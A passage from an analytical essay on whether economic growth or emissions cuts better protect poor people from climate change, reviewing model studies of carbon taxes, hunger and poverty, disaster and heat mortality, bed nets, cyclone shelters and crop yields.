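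Hasegawa and colleagues conceded less about other kinds of damage. They replied that the effect of ozone pollution on the results is ambiguous, that sea level rise would have little effect on worldwide food production, and that nobody had yet measured the global effect of losing pollinators. Their main results leave out the boost that extra carbon dioxide may give to crops, which favours the critics' case by making warming look worse.

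The critics' most important objection was that a uniform carbon tax is unrealistic and contrary to the UN climate convention, which asks more of rich countries. Hasegawa and colleagues replied that such a tax is the standard way to model the cheapest emissions cuts, and that exempting some regions or industries would make the remaining cuts much more expensive and might put ambitious targets out of reach. They agreed that a uniform tax can harm vulnerable people. In most of their models, the revenue is not returned to the people who pay more for food, so those simulations show the effects of taxing the world's poorest farmers and shoppers without compensating them.

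### What it costs to protect people from hunger

In *Inclusive climate change mitigation and food security policy under 1.5°C climate goal*, Fujimori, Hasegawa and colleagues (2018) used one of these models to estimate what protection would cost. Without climate policy, the number of people at risk of hunger falls from 795 million in 2015 to 238 million in 2050. With a carbon tax and no protection, it falls more slowly, to 322 million in 2050 if warming stays below 2°C and to 369 million if it stays below 1.5°C.

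Higher food prices cause 88% of the extra hunger in the 1.5°C case, and lost income causes the rest. The malaria deaths in the 2001 simulation came entirely from lost income, so cheap solar power does more to prevent those deaths than to prevent the hunger. It may still help with hunger by reducing the demand for energy crops.

Growth still matters more to hunger than the tax does. Without climate policy, 110 million people are at risk of hunger in 2050 in the sustainable future and 638 million in the future of rival regions, mainly because incomes and populations differ. That gap of 528 million is about four times the 131 million that the 1.5°C target adds in the middle future.

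Fujimori and colleagues tried four remedies. Exempting farm emissions from the tax barely helped, because energy crops and new forests still made land scarce and kept food expensive. The exemption left 352 million people at risk and led to another 0.3°C of warming. A tax on bioenergy, with the proceeds going towards food, did somewhat better and still met the climate target, but another 20 million people remained at risk.

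Redistribution within each region removed all the extra hunger, and so did aid from rich countries. Either one changed world welfare by less than 0.1%, compared with 3.7% for the emissions cuts. Aid lowered rich countries' welfare by about 0.5% for the 1.5°C target and 0.24% for 2°C.

These remedies work so well partly by assumption. For redistribution within regions, the model requires households to eat as much as they would have without a climate policy, and calculates the cost. It also has only one average household per region. The estimated costs therefore assume a programme that works perfectly. Fujimori and colleagues list some reasons why a real one would not: donors can change their minds, food prices swing, and long-term aid may discourage local farmers from improving their methods.

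They also tested higher crop yields, a remedy closer to ordinary development. If yields in low-income countries rose 50% more than expected, 253 million people would be at risk in the 2°C case, close to the 238 million without climate policy. They could not estimate what the higher yields would cost.

In 2019 Fujimori, Hasegawa and colleagues repeated the exercise with six models. The abstract of *A multi-model assessment of food security implications of climate change mitigation* reports that careless climate policy could put another 160 million people at risk of hunger in 2050, and that avoiding this would cost about 0.18% of world GDP. A press release from NIES (2019), the Japanese environmental institute where some of the team worked, gives a range of 130 to 280 million, depending on the scenario. The models leave out warming's harm to crops, so they cannot show whether emissions cuts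 are worth making.

The cost of help depends heavily on its form. In the accepted manuscript, subsidies that hold food prices down cost 0.51% of world GDP for the 2°C target, food aid costs 0.12%, and aid for only those at risk of hunger costs 0.01%. Food aid costs less than subsidies because people cut back only a little when food becomes more expensive. If prices rise by 10% and people buy 2% less, a subsidy has to cover 10% of everybody's food bill, while aid only has to replace the missing 2%. Aiding only those at risk of hunger requires identifying them, so Fujimori and colleagues treat 0.01% as a minimum.

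### Returning the revenue

*Revenue recycling* means returning the large revenue from a carbon tax to households or sending it to poorer countries. Suppose the tax is $50 per tonne of carbon dioxide. An American who emits 15 tonnes a year pays $750, and a Malawian who emits a fifth of a tonne pays $10. If the two share the revenue equally, each receives $380, and the Malawian gains $370 after tax. If each country keeps its own revenue and other Malawians emit the same amount, the Malawian gets back only the $10 they paid.

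This probably explains much of what Zhao, Fujimori and colleagues (2025) found with two integrated assessment models in *The multi-faceted global poverty and income inequality landscape in a decarbonizing world*. Without careful design, strict climate policy increased poverty and inequality, above all in India and sub-Saharan Africa. Sharing each country's revenue equally among its people offset the harm to income distribution, but it might not be enough to end poverty, especially in much of sub-Saharan Africa.

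Young-Brun, Dennig and colleagues (2025), in *Within-country inequality and the shaping of a just global climate policy*, compared more ways to return carbon tax revenue. Their model divides each of 179 countries into ten income groups and assumes that climate change does proportionally more damage to poorer groups. In the model, the world warms by 2.9°C by 2100 without climate policy, and each of six combinations of taxes and payments limits warming to 2°C. Young-Brun and colleagues compare the six by welfare, measured as average consumption reduced to account for inequality.

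Welfare rises most if everyone in the world receives an equal share of the revenue from a uniform tax. The gain reaches 15%, but the scheme transfers up to 2.25% of world GDP between countries. In 2030, the poorest half of people in low-income countries gain an average of about $430 each, while the poorest half in rich countries lose slightly.

A more modest scheme compensates low-income countries for climate damage and leaves the rest of the revenue in the countries where it was collected. The compensation costs about $100 billion in 2030 (5% of the revenue) and $500 billion in 2050 (15%). World welfare rises by up to 5%. The poorest half in low-income countries gain about $190 each in 2030, and the poorest half in rich countries gain too. Later in the century, the revenue no longer covers the compensation, because damage grows while revenue falls toward zero along with emissions.

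Most of the early gains come from moving money to poor people, which governments could do without a carbon tax. Two of the schemes return to each income group exactly what it paid, which helps to separate the effect of redistribution from that of a cooler climate. Under those two schemes, welfare improves only later, as the climate benefits build up. All six schemes lower the world's average consumption until about the middle of the century. The simulations are therefore consistent with the view that emissions cuts are costly at first, but they also show that the revenue is large enough to leave poor people better off.

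Young-Brun and colleagues assume that redistribution costs almost nothing, but admit that this is doubtful in the least developed countries. A government cannot easily pay its poorest citizens a dividend if it does not know who they are. The model also leaves out trade, so it does not include any harm that lower oil sales would do to a country like Nigeria.

If governments refuse to transfer any money, the best option in the model is a higher carbon tax in rich countries than in poor ones. This raises the total cost of cutting emissions but still holds warming to 2°C. Hasegawa and colleagues' warning that exemptions could put the target out of reach may therefore apply more to full exemptions than to lower rates.

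### Why $1.2 trillion a year removes so little poverty

*Potential of supporting developing countries by using carbon tax revenue*, by Umehara, Fan and colleagues, simulates a uniform carbon price from 2030 that limits warming to 1.5°C, with more discouraging results. If each country returns the revenue to its own households, another 180 million people live on less than $2.15 a day in 2050. Developing countries lose 7.5% of their consumption between 2030 and 2050.

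Rich countries then give away some or all of their carbon revenue. If they give it all, an average of $1.2 trillion a year, the loss in developing countries falls to 2.8%, but the number of poor people falls by only 44 million. About 136 million more people are still poor than without the climate policy.

By the paper's figures, about 440 million people would be in extreme poverty in 2050 without the transfers. Shared among them alone, the $1.2 trillion would give each person about $2,700 a year, more than three times the poverty line. Umehara and colleagues instead divide the money among developing regions in proportion to GDP, so the larger and richer economies get most of it. Their model does not direct the money towards the poor within each region. They say a different division would not change the overall results much. That may be right for total consumption, but it can hardly be right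 for poverty. They themselves cite an earlier study in which a fifth of rich countries' carbon revenue would be enough to close the world's poverty gap in 2030, with warming held to 2°C.

### Cleaner air

None of these hunger and poverty figures includes the health benefits of burning less coal and oil. In *Global climate justice and the future of air quality co-benefits*, published in *The Lancet Global Health*, Scovronick, Shiwang and colleagues (2026) estimate that holding warming to 2°C would prevent more than 13.5 million early deaths from air pollution between 2020 and 2050, mostly in middle-income countries. That is far more than the roughly 400,000 deaths added by the costlier cuts in the malaria simulation, although only rich countries cut emissions in that simulation, which would do little for air quality in cities like Delhi. Still, if a study ignores air pollution, a climate policy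 that improves the health of the poor can appear to harm it.

Sparing poor countries from high carbon prices reduces the health benefits of cleaner air. Scovronick and colleagues compared a uniform carbon price with prices that rise with national income. Income-based prices reduce the burden on poorer countries, but those countries burn more coal, and nearly 4 million fewer early deaths are prevented. In India in 2050, fine-particle concentrations fall by about 16.5 micrograms per cubic metre under the uniform price, but by only 11.1 under the income-based price. Unlike most developing countries, India is better off overall under the uniform price, even though it pays more.

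The best result came from combining lower carbon prices in poorer countries with ordinary pollution controls, such as scrubbers on power plants. For almost all of those countries, the money saved by making smaller emissions cuts more than paid for the controls. Climate policy should not get full credit for the 13.5 million lives saved, because a government that wanted only to reduce deaths from air pollution could install scrubbers and keep its coal plants. But where a government would not otherwise have installed them, the lives saved are a real benefit of the emissions cuts.

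Emissions cuts might make some poor countries richer. In the simulations by Scovronick and colleagues, low-income countries have by far the best ratio of benefits to costs, and the avoided climate damage alone far exceeds what they pay. But the damage estimates come from GIVE, a model in which growth does not make countries less vulnerable, so anyone who accepts Schelling's argument will think the estimates are too high. The benefits also build up slowly. Cheaper oil could help sooner, since many poor countries import it, but Fujimori and colleagues found in 2018 that this saving was too small to make up for the cost of the cuts. In these simulations, poor countries that gain in the next decade or two do so mainly through transfers and cleaner air, and faster growth comes later, if at all.

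### Will the money arrive?

When Fujimori and colleagues wrote in 2018, rich countries' total development aid was 0.32% of their national income. The food programme in that paper for the 1.5°C target would cost about another 0.5% of national income. Umehara and colleagues note that governments at COP29 in 2024 raised the climate finance goal from $100 billion to $300 billion a year, while by one estimate developing countries will need more than $600 billion a year by 2030. The transfers in Umehara and colleagues' largest scheme are four times the new goal, which governments may not meet. Aid budgets are shrinking, and the COP31 text did not increase financial help.

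Transfers on the scale of $1.2 trillion a year therefore look very unlikely. The $100 billion for climate damage in 2030 is conceivable but would take up a third of the new goal. Feeding only the people whom the tax would make hungry would cost much less, at 0.01% of world GDP, or roughly $10 billion a year in today's economy. Identifying those people would be a bigger obstacle than raising the money.

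A uniform carbon tax on the world's farms is about as unlikely as the large transfers. No institution can impose one, and governments in Africa and South Asia have little reason to accept it without compensation. Governments are much more likely to agree to a carbon tax that is lower in poor countries or exempts them.

Bioenergy is a more realistic danger because it can expand without the agreement of the countries where people would go hungry. Hasegawa and colleagues point out that the United States, Brazil and the European Union already support biofuels through subsidies, tax breaks or blending rules, and that these policies divert substantial amounts of crops to fuel. A rich country that tightened a blending rule to meet its emissions target could raise the price of maize in Malawi without taxing farmers there, and it would collect no carbon revenue to send as compensation.

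## Disaster records and health programmes: what reduced deaths?

The simulations start from the assumption that growth protects people. Disaster databases, which list the deaths and losses from floods, storms and other catastrophes, offer a way to check it. According to *Human cost of natural disasters*, the average disaster kills 332 people in a low-income country and 105 in a high-income one. This is consistent with the assumption, but rich countries also have more schooling, better forecasts and more capable governments, and researchers have struggled to show how much of the difference comes from income itself.

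### Comparisons between countries

In *The Death Toll from Natural Disasters* (2005), the economist Matthew Kahn studied 73 countries from 1980 to 2002. Rich countries had about as many disasters as poor ones but fewer deaths. Democracies and countries with better institutions also had fewer deaths.

Skidmore and Toya (2005), in *Economic Development and the Impacts of Natural Disasters*, tried to separate the effect of income from other parts of development. The version they published in 2007 covers 3,210 disasters between 1960 and 2003 and controls for disaster type and each country's population and area. Doubling income was associated with 10% fewer deaths per disaster, and an extra year of schooling for the average adult with 9% fewer. The income effect was 65% in the rich OECD countries and 11% in developing countries, the opposite of what Schelling's argument would suggest. But growth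 also pays for schools, so the 11% leaves out any effect growth has on deaths through schooling.

Mercer and Reed (2013), in *Replication of "Economic Development and the Impacts of Natural Disasters"*, reproduced the published results exactly. When they updated the data, the effect of doubling income on deaths shrank to about 6%, too small to distinguish from chance. Revised figures for schooling and the size of government accounted for nearly all of the change.

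Mercer and Reed then compared each country with itself over time, which removes the influence of lasting features such as geography. Doubling income went with 34% to 38% fewer deaths, but that estimate also includes the effects of everything else that improved over the same decades. Once they removed the progress that all countries shared, which would include better satellites and medicine, the figure dropped to between 3% and 9%. The margin of error on the 3% estimate runs from about 29% fewer deaths to 32% more, so the data are too noisy to show whether income saves lives.

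Ferreira, Hamilton and Vincent (2013), in *Does development reduce fatalities from natural disasters?*, studied 2,171 large floods in 92 countries. Higher income and better government seemed to reduce deaths, but this effect disappeared when the researchers accounted for lasting differences between countries. They also found that income affects deaths indirectly, by changing how often and how badly a country floods, and that this indirect effect reduces deaths on balance only in lower-income countries.

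In *Does rising income increase or decrease damage risk from natural disasters?*, Kellenberg and Mobarak (2008) found almost the reverse. In their data, the risk from floods rises with income until GDP per head reaches $5,044, then falls. The risk peaks at $4,688 for windstorms and $3,360 for landslides. Their explanation is that people change their behaviour as they earn more, for instance by moving. A family that leaves a farm for a job in a port may end up on a crowded flood plain long before the city can afford to drain it. Earthquakes and extreme temperatures show no such peak, which fits this explanation because people's choices affect their exposure to those hazards less. If Kellenberg and Mobarak are right, growth puts people in the poorest countries in more danger for a while, unless their governments control where people build.

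### Vulnerability since 1980

To measure vulnerability, researchers have to estimate how many people were exposed to each hazard. Jongman, Winsemius and colleagues (2015), in *Declining vulnerability to river floods and the global benefits of adaptation*, used daily weather data and a model of the world's rivers to map the land that would have flooded each year without defences, then counted the people and GDP on it. Formetta and Feyen (2019), in *Empirical evidence of declining global vulnerability to climate-related hazards*, used a simpler method for seven kinds of hazard. They drew a circle around each of 16,412 recorded events and counted the people and GDP inside.

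| | River floods, 1990 to 2010 (Jongman and colleagues) | Seven hazards, 1980–1989 to 2007–2016 (Formetta and Feyen) |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths | down in high-income countries, no clear trend in low-income ones | no significant trend, 1980–2016 |
| Deaths per person exposed | down by more than half | down about 85% |
| Dollar losses | up | up by $2.6 billion a year, 1980–2016 |
| Losses as a share of exposed GDP | down by more than half | down nearly 80% |

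Both studies found that vulnerability is lower where incomes are higher, and that it fell fastest in poor countries. Jongman and colleagues looked for a peak like Kellenberg and Mobarak's and found no clear sign of one. Around 2010, people in low-income countries were still 17 times as likely to die in a flood of a given extent as people in high-income countries.

Growth explains the timing less well. Death rates from floods in low-income and lower-middle-income countries rose again after 2000, in a decade when many of those economies were growing fast. Floods in Pakistan killed 2,000 people in 1992, but larger floods between 1994 and 1997 killed far fewer. Jongman and colleagues suggest the first disaster led people to prepare better, though it may also have killed or driven out those most at risk. Either way, Pakistan's income can't have changed enough in two years to explain the difference.

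The river model is also rough. Year-to-year differences in exposure explain only about 15% of the variation in flood deaths worldwide. In the North Korean floods of 1995, reported losses were fifteen times the GDP that the model estimated was exposed to flooding.

### What the databases miss

Governments in poor countries often fail to report disasters, and did so more often in the 1980s. Jongman and colleagues conclude that vulnerability probably fell even more steeply than the records show, because missing deaths make the past look safer than it was. That reasoning works for their method because they use a model to estimate how many people were exposed to a flood, whether or not anyone reported it.

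The bias may be in the opposite direction for Formetta and Feyen, who count people only around recorded events. The trend they report implies that recorded events roughly tripled between their first decade and their last. If many of the additional events are small floods that would have gone unrecorded in 1985, the typical event will look less deadly even if no one has become safer.

Formetta and Feyen also use the median event of each year, so their 85% fall describes a typical disaster, although most deaths occur in a few very large ones. In Skidmore and Toya's data, the median disaster killed 25 people and the mean was 290. One event with 138,865 deaths, evidently the 1991 cyclone in Bangladesh, accounts for 15% of the total. Windstorms killed about 320,000 people in Formetta and Feyen's records, and most of those deaths probably came from two storms, the 1991 cyclone and Cyclone Nargis,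 which struck Myanmar in 2008. Any long-run trend in storm deaths therefore depends heavily on storms around the Bay of Bengal.

Earthquakes distort the totals further. They caused more than half of the 1.35 million disaster deaths between 1996 and 2015, according to *Poverty & Death*, a report from the UN's disaster agency, UNDRR. Results that pool all disasters, as Skidmore and Toya's do, therefore only partly reflect weather disasters.

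Some climate hazards hardly appear in disaster records. The insurer Munich Re's database, which both studies of vulnerability over time used, lists no deaths from drought and only 231 heatwaves. Its figures make people in rich countries look more vulnerable to heat than people in poor ones. Formetta and Feyen attribute this to poor countries' failure to record heat as a cause of death, which is why researchers usually study heat deaths using death registers instead.

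Disaster databases also miss some of the benefit of wealth. If a storm kills nobody because the houses were strong, it may never be recorded. Mercer and Reed tried to allow for this by treating every disaster with five deaths or fewer as if the exact number were unknown. They admit the fix is improvised, because the databases have no single threshold for what counts as a disaster.

### Losses grow with income

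*Economic growth and risk taking* (2013) reports that better protection has greatly reduced disaster casualties, but economic losses have grown as fast as the economy or faster in both rich and poor countries. The economist Hallegatte, who wrote the World Bank working paper *An exploration of the link between development, economic growth, and natural risk*, suggests that growth pays for better defences and people then build more behind them, so disasters become less frequent but more expensive. For example, a levee that stops ordinary floods makes it sensible to build a factory on low ground, but a rare flood that tops the levee destroys the factory. The factory may still have been worth building if it earned more over the years than the flood cost.

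In Hallegatte's model, average losses grow faster than income in poor countries and more slowly in rich ones, so the income elasticity of dollar damage falls from above 1 to below 1 as income rises. In the FUND model, sub-Saharan Africa's elasticity rises instead, because most of the region's early damage is from disease. Growth can therefore protect a poor country's children from diarrhoea while increasing its flood losses.

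Whether losses fall as a share of income is much less clear. In Skidmore and Toya's results, doubling income was associated with an 8% smaller share of GDP lost per disaster, a difference that could be due to chance. Mercer and Reed found a reduction of between 68% and 94%, the only benefit of development that held up in their tests. The top of that range is hard to believe, because it would mean that doubling income cuts the dollars lost in each disaster by almost 90%. GDP also enters their equation twice, so an error that overstates a country's GDP also understates the share of GDP it lost. Fewer than half of the disasters in their data have a damage figure.

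Other evidence points the opposite way. *High-income does not protect against hurricane losses* finds that in the United States relative losses rise more than proportionally with income per head. A UN report on the website PreventionWeb estimates that between 1980 and 2010 the risk of cyclone losses grew more slowly than GDP per head in East and South Asia but faster in every other region it covers. That comparison is biased against growth because it uses total losses but income per person, so population growth alone raises the ratio. Tol's usual figure, a 22% smaller share for each doubling of income, is somewhere in the middle of the range of findings, but the records are not enough to establish it, even for storms.

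### Cyclone warnings and shelters

Countries with similar incomes can differ greatly in how well they protect people. *Understanding the adaptation deficit* (2015), a working paper on cyclones and floods, separates demand for protection, which rises strongly with income everywhere, from how efficiently a country provides it. Efficiency tends to be low where governments spend little, incomes are unequal and governance is bad. *Political development predicts reduced human cost of flooding* links democracy, sound institutions and peace to fewer flood deaths between 2000 and 2018. But Ferreira and colleagues found little evidence that better government reduces flood deaths, and Skidmore and Toya found that smaller government was associated with fewer losses. Individual programmes provide clearer evidence than these averages.

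In 1999 a cyclone killed more than 10,000 people in the Indian state of Odisha. A similar storm, Phailin, hit the same region in 2013 and killed fewer than 50, although more people lived in its path. Between the two storms, as Jongman and colleagues describe, the authorities had created a disaster agency, warning systems and shelters. If incomes there had doubled over the same period, Skidmore and Toya's estimate for developing countries implies that this would have reduced 10,000 deaths to about 8,900. With the largest estimated effect in the replication, there would still have been about 6,200.

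Bangladesh made the same change on a larger scale. A cyclone in 1970 killed at least 300,000 people there. The government and the Red Crescent then organised volunteers who pass on warnings by megaphone and lead their neighbours to raised concrete shelters, many of which double as schools. Bangladesh still had far too few shelters in 1991, when the next great cyclone killed about 139,000 people. In 2007 Cyclone Sidr, a storm of comparable strength, killed about 3,400 by the official count.

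Tol attributes most of the fall in deaths to the warnings and shelters, and notes that it happened despite rapid population growth. Some of the difference was luck, because Sidr came ashore near the Sundarbans, a mangrove forest that weakened the surge. Economic growth doubtless also helped, through roads, radios and sturdier buildings. But Bangladesh was still a low-income country in 2007, and foreign donors had paid for a substantial part of the programme. A country evidently doesn't have to be rich to stop cyclones from killing people by the hundred thousand.

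Tol notes that the shelters did not reduce the material damage from floods. A family can walk to a shelter in an hour, but it has to leave its house and rice crop behind. Protecting houses and fields takes embankments, drainage and stronger buildings, which cost far more than a warning, so income probably matters more for protecting property than for saving lives.

### Bed nets

The evidence for insecticide-treated bed nets is stronger than anything in the disaster records, because researchers tested the nets in randomised trials. In those trials, nets reduced deaths from all causes among young children by about a sixth. Donors then paid for hundreds of millions of nets, and health workers gave most of them away.

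Tol writes that malaria deaths in Africa fell by half as a result, a smaller proportional drop than in Bangladesh's cyclone deaths but one that saved many more lives. For this he cites Bhatt and colleagues (2015), who measured infection and illness instead of deaths. They estimated that the infection rate halved between 2000 and 2015, that cases of illness fell by 40%, and that nets, drugs and indoor spraying prevented 663 million cases, 68% of them through nets.

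The World Health Organization's *World Malaria Report 2015* estimates that sub-Saharan Africa had 943 million fewer malaria cases than it would have had if rates had stayed at their 2000 level. Control measures therefore explain about 70% of the reduction, and nets alone explain nearly half. Growth, the spread of cities and all other changes in those years could together have directly contributed at most the remaining 30%. Growth may also have helped governments to deliver the nets.

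### Public goods, growth and the price of a life

Both programmes support the view that cheap public goods are the best early protection against death, and give much weaker support to the view that economic growth is. They only partly fit Schelling's Conjecture, because neither Bangladesh's programme nor the malaria programmes were designed to deal with climate change, and most of the people they saved would have been in danger even without climate change.

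GiveWell, an American charity evaluator, has put the cost of saving a life with bed nets at roughly $5,000. In Tol and Dowlatabadi's simulation, modest emissions cuts cost at least fifty times as much, at $250,000 to $450,000 for each life saved from malaria and similar diseases. The gap is smaller if only deaths caused by warming count. Symons and colleagues project that warming will add deaths equal to 3% or 4% of the current malaria total. If only that share of the lives that nets save counts as protection from climate change, nets cost around $150,000 per climate death prevented. On this very rough reckoning, emissions cuts still cost two or three times as much as nets, but they have other benefits that the simulation's figure ignores.

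The fiftyfold advantage is still a good reason to spend aid on nets, but it overstates how well nets protect people from the climate in particular.

Growth may matter most for keeping such programmes going, because a country that has grown richer can pay for them itself. A bed net wears out after about three years, and volunteers need training and working radios every cyclone season. A country that depends on donors for these things can lose much of its protection within a few years of the United States or Britain cutting its aid budget.

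## Statistical studies of heat, deaths, harvests and output

Disaster databases miss most heat deaths, so economists estimate them by matching death registers with weather records. They use the same method for harvests, crime and national output. For each, they can then check whether richer places suffer less from the same weather.

### Comparing a place with itself

Researchers study the effects of heat by comparing each place with itself over time, because countries such as Mali and Norway differ in far more than temperature. If a district has ten more days at 35°C this year than last year, and 20 more people per 100,000 die, each extra hot day seems to cause 2 deaths per 100,000. Nobody chooses the weather, so over many districts and years this method comes close to an experiment. Researchers also remove the effects of events that all districts share in a given year, such as a flu epidemic.

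The next step is to see whether a hot day does less harm where incomes are higher. A simple version of the equation is

effect of a hot day = a + b × (logarithm of income) + c × (average local temperature)

The same hot day kills fewer people in richer places if b is negative, and fewer in places used to heat if c is negative.

The estimate of b is much less reliable than the estimate of a hot day's effect. A district's weather varies by chance from year to year, but rich districts differ from poor ones in many ways besides income, including their hospitals and public services. Some of the protection attributed to income may therefore come from good government. The studies of disaster deaths had the same problem.

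### Deaths from heat and cold

The projection behind Gates's claim that "development is adaptation" comes from the largest study of this kind, *Valuing the Global Mortality Consequences of Climate Change Accounting for Adaptation Costs and Benefits* (2022). Carleton, Jina and colleagues collected death records from districts in 40 countries, covering 38% of the world's people, and divided them into three age groups, under 5, 5 to 64 and over 64.

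Death rates follow a U-shaped curve, lowest on mild days and rising towards both extremes of temperature, especially among old people. Compared with a day at 20°C, one day at 35°C causes about 4.7 extra deaths per 100,000 people over 64. The curve is flatter where incomes are higher. It is also flatter at the hot end in hot climates and at the cold end in cold ones, because people prepare for the weather they expect.

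Carleton and colleagues then combined these curves with projections of climate, population and income. The table shows their average results for a future with high emissions.

| What the projection includes | Extra deaths per 100,000 people in 2100 |
|---|---|
| No income growth and no adaptation to a hotter climate | 221 |
| Income growth only | a little over 100 |
| Income growth and adaptation | 73 |
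| Both, with the cost of adaptation converted into deaths | 85 |

In a world of 10 billion people, 73 per 100,000 would be 7.3 million deaths a year.

The cost of adaptation is hard to observe, so Carleton and colleagues infer it from people's choices. Seattle and Houston have similar incomes, but a hot day is less deadly in Houston, where people have invested more in keeping cool. People in Seattle could afford the same protection but haven't bought it, presumably because it costs more than it would be worth to them in their milder climate. As Seattle warms, more people there will buy it.

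The effect on deaths varies widely around the average. With high emissions, by the end of the century climate change would add about 160 deaths per 100,000 people a year in Accra, Ghana, and prevent about 230 in Oslo, where winters would become less dangerous.

The death records behind these curves come from Europe, the United States, Japan, China, Brazil, Mexico and Chile, with none from sub-Saharan Africa. The figure for Accra therefore depends on the assumption that Ghanaians respond to heat in the same way as people elsewhere with the same income and climate. The evidence that income protects people is scarcest for the poorest countries, where Schelling's argument matters most.

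Carleton and colleagues estimate that the deaths caused by emitting one more tonne of carbon dioxide cost $36.6 in a high-emissions scenario, or about $134 per tonne of carbon. Half of their estimates lie between −$7.8 and $73.0 per tonne of carbon dioxide, so even the sign is uncertain. In a moderate-emissions scenario, the central estimate is $17.1 per tonne of carbon dioxide, or $63 per tonne of carbon.

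Both central estimates far exceed the $6.74 per tonne of carbon that Agarwala and Tol obtained for all climate damage. Discounting explains some of the gap. But Carleton and colleagues also allow for falling vulnerability, so allowing for it is not enough to make the social cost of carbon small.

### Would faster growth prevent more deaths?

In the Climate Impact Lab's model, faster growth would cut deaths further, as Gates inferred, but with diminishing returns. The model uses the logarithm of income, so each doubling of income flattens the curve relating temperature to deaths by roughly the same amount, and each doubling takes more dollars than the last.

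Suppose a day at 35°C kills 10 people per million where income is $1,000 a head, and each doubling of income prevents 2 of those deaths. The first extra $1,000 prevents 2 deaths, but going from $9,000 to $10,000 prevents only 0.3. If income grows by the expected 3% a year for 75 years, deaths per million fall from 10 to 3.6. If it grows by 3.5% a year, they fall to 2.6. The extra half a percentage point of growth therefore prevents about one more death per million, on top of the roughly six that the expected growth prevents.

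That is a worthwhile gain, and it may be larger where growth would otherwise be slow. The lab's main scenario is fairly pessimistic, with rivalry between regions and slow growth in poor countries. But the well-known reduction of more than half comes from growth that the scenario already includes. To estimate what extra aid would achieve, a donor needs the much smaller effect of growth beyond what the scenario assumes.

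Carleton and colleagues also assumed in their projection that rising income does not make people more sensitive to temperature. This is reasonable for most places, but it rules out results like those of Tol's early simulations, in which development led Asians to live longer but also to die more often of heat-related heart disease.

The larger uncertainty is whether a country that grows richer will resemble today's rich countries. If income lowers heat deaths mainly because it pays for cooling and hospitals, extra growth should help. If rich countries are safer because capable governments made them both rich and safe, a faster-growing country with a weak government may gain little. Gates also argues that vaccinated children are more likely to survive a heatwave or a food shortage (PBS, *Bill Gates calls for climate fight to shift focus from curbing emissions*). That may well be true, but it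 can't be tested with a curve based on income and temperature.

Emissions matter at least as much as growth in the lab's projections. The mortality cost in 2100 is roughly four-fifths lower under moderate emissions than under high emissions, even after accounting for growth and adaptation. The lab's work therefore supports Gates's case for mitigation as strongly as his case for development.

### Air conditioning

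The best evidence on how money prevents heat deaths comes from the United States. In *Adapting to Climate Change*, Barreca, Clay and colleagues (2016) matched monthly deaths in each state with the weather over the twentieth century. The effect of a day averaging above 80°F (about 27°C) on deaths fell by 75%, almost all of it after 1960.

Air conditioning spread through American homes in those decades, faster in some states than in others. Barreca and colleagues used these differences to separate its effect from those of electricity and access to doctors. They found that home air conditioning explained essentially the whole decline and that the other two explained little of it.

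Income therefore protected Americans largely by letting them buy air conditioners once those existed. Americans in 1950 were richer than most Indians are now, but hardly any had air conditioning at home. People in a poor country today can buy protection that people in a richer country could not buy then, if they can afford the electricity and the supply is reliable. So cheaper air conditioners and better power grids might save lives sooner than general growth would.

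Barreca and colleagues estimated that home air conditioning was worth $85 billion to $185 billion in 2012 dollars to American consumers, beyond what they paid for it. Tol's simulation of aid to Africa left out this kind of benefit.

More recent American data are less encouraging. In *Are We Adapting to Climate Change?*, Burke, Zahid and colleagues (2024) used county death records since 1968 and found that the effect of a day at 30°C or 35°C on deaths fell until the 2000s but then rebounded. In the latest decade it was higher than in the previous two and only slightly lower than in the 1970s and 1980s, even though incomes had kept rising. Most homes already had air conditioning by then, which might explain why progress stopped but not why it reversed.

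Warming still lowers the total number of temperature-related deaths in the United States, because Americans face extreme cold far more often than extreme heat. Burke and colleagues find that this benefit is shrinking quickly, because cold days have become less deadly while hot days have not, and the population has grown fastest in warm places.

A heatwave killed about 15,000 people in France in 2003, and the government responded with warnings and other measures. Heat deaths fell substantially in the 2010s, but the French had previously been much more sensitive to heat than other Europeans, and the improvement only brought them level. France was already rich in 2003, yet it seems to have taken a disaster to bring about this improvement, which suggests that a rich country can leave much of the protection available to it unused.

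### Harvests in rich and poor regions

Wealth offers little protection for crops. *Impacts of climate change on global agriculture accounting for adaptation* (Hultgren, Nath and colleagues, 2025) estimates how weather affects maize, soybeans, rice, wheat, cassava and sorghum. According to the Climate Impact Lab's summary, the data cover more than 12,600 regions in 54 countries, and the six crops supply two-thirds of the world's crop calories.

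The study does not observe most of what farmers do. It assumes that farmers with similar climates, incomes and irrigation make similar decisions. If extreme heat reduces one region's harvest by a smaller share than another's, the study counts the difference as adaptation, whether the farmers changed varieties, planting dates or something else.

Each degree of global warming reduces food production by about 120 kilocalories per person per day, or 4.4% of recommended consumption. With very high emissions, adaptation and income growth together prevent 23% of the losses in 2050 and 34% at the end of the century. With moderate emissions, they prevent only 6% and 12%.

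Viglione (2025), in *Staple crops yields face ‘substantial losses’ in warming world*, reports regional yield losses under moderate emissions. Adaptation and income growth reduce the loss in 2098 from 16% to 11.6% in Africa, but only from 21.0% to 20.8% in North America. The largest losses are in the richest fifth of regions and the poorest tenth.

With very high emissions, yields fall by up to 41% in the rich breadbaskets and by 28% in the poorest regions, where many people depend on cassava. The middle group, where many farmers have already adapted to a hot climate and some have plenty of rain, loses about 18%. Adaptation also helps some crops much more than others. It removes 79% of the projected rice loss in 2100 but has no statistically detectable effect on wheat.

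Hultgren, as Viglione reports, explains that protecting crops from heat costs farmers money or lowers their yields. In a mild climate, farmers do best with varieties that produce the most in normal years, even if those varieties fail badly in great heat. Hardier varieties would save the harvest in a bad year but produce less in normal ones. The richest farms can therefore be the most vulnerable to heat. Something similar may have happened in Brazil, where Burke and colleagues found that maize and soy became roughly twice as sensitive to warming between the 1970s and the 2010s. Over that period, farming there became much more intensive but still relied mostly on rain. Poorer weather records in the early decades may account for part of the change.

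Wealth still protects the farmers themselves, so yields alone are a poor measure of who suffers. An American farmer who loses a third of the maize crop can draw on insurance and buy food, while a Malawian family that grows its own food may go hungry. American losses would also raise world food prices, which hurts poor people who buy food.

Hultgren compared the crop loss at 3°C of warming to everyone giving up breakfast. In *Economic development is key to addressing climate change*, Burgess objects that development raises yields and also causes much of the warming, so it makes no sense to compare a warmer world with an equally rich but cooler one. The objection is strong when an emissions cut would slow growth a lot. But comparing equally rich worlds is right for a cut that costs little, such as replacing a coal plant with cheaper solar power, because the cut reduces warming while leaving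 incomes about the same.

The harvest losses cost about $18 per tonne of carbon dioxide emitted, or $66 per tonne of carbon. Estimates range from $0.99 to $49.48 per tonne of carbon dioxide, depending on assumptions about policy.

### Why people may not leave the land

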